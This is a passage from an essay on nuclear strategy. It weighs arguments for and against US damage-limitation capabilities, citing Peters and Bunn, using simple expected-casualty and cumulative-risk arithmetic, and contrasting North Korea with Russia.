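Some strategists want to be able to find and destroy nuclear weapons because deterrence might fail. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Peters (2026) argues that the United States should stop accepting mutual vulnerability now that it faces two nuclear peers, and should have offensive strike options and missile defence instead. Peters's reason is that any two of the three countries could combine to gain first-strike superiority over the third. But even two countries searching together would struggle to find American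 submarines in the open ocean, so the danger Peters describes is a better reason for the United States to protect those submarines than to hunt other countries' weapons.

The humanitarian argument for damage limitation is stronger. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 50 million people in a country, or 20 million if the country first destroyed most of the enemy's weapons. Being able to destroy them would reduce expected deaths as long as it made war less than two and a half times as likely (50 / 20). Nobody can measure how much more likely it would make war, which is one reason the dispute has lasted so long.

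In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) gives a reason to think the increase could be large. One reason a leader might deliberately start a nuclear war is the belief that the opponent's forces are vulnerable enough for a damage-limiting strike. Bunn also warns that even a chance of one in 1,000 per year adds up. Over a century it comes to about 10 per cent, and if the yearly risk were two and a half times as high, the total would be about 22 per cent.

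Damage limitation makes the most sense against North Korea, where better tracking might save several cities. Against Russia, so many weapons would survive that the number of deaths might hardly fall, and Russian leaders would still have reason to fear an attack.
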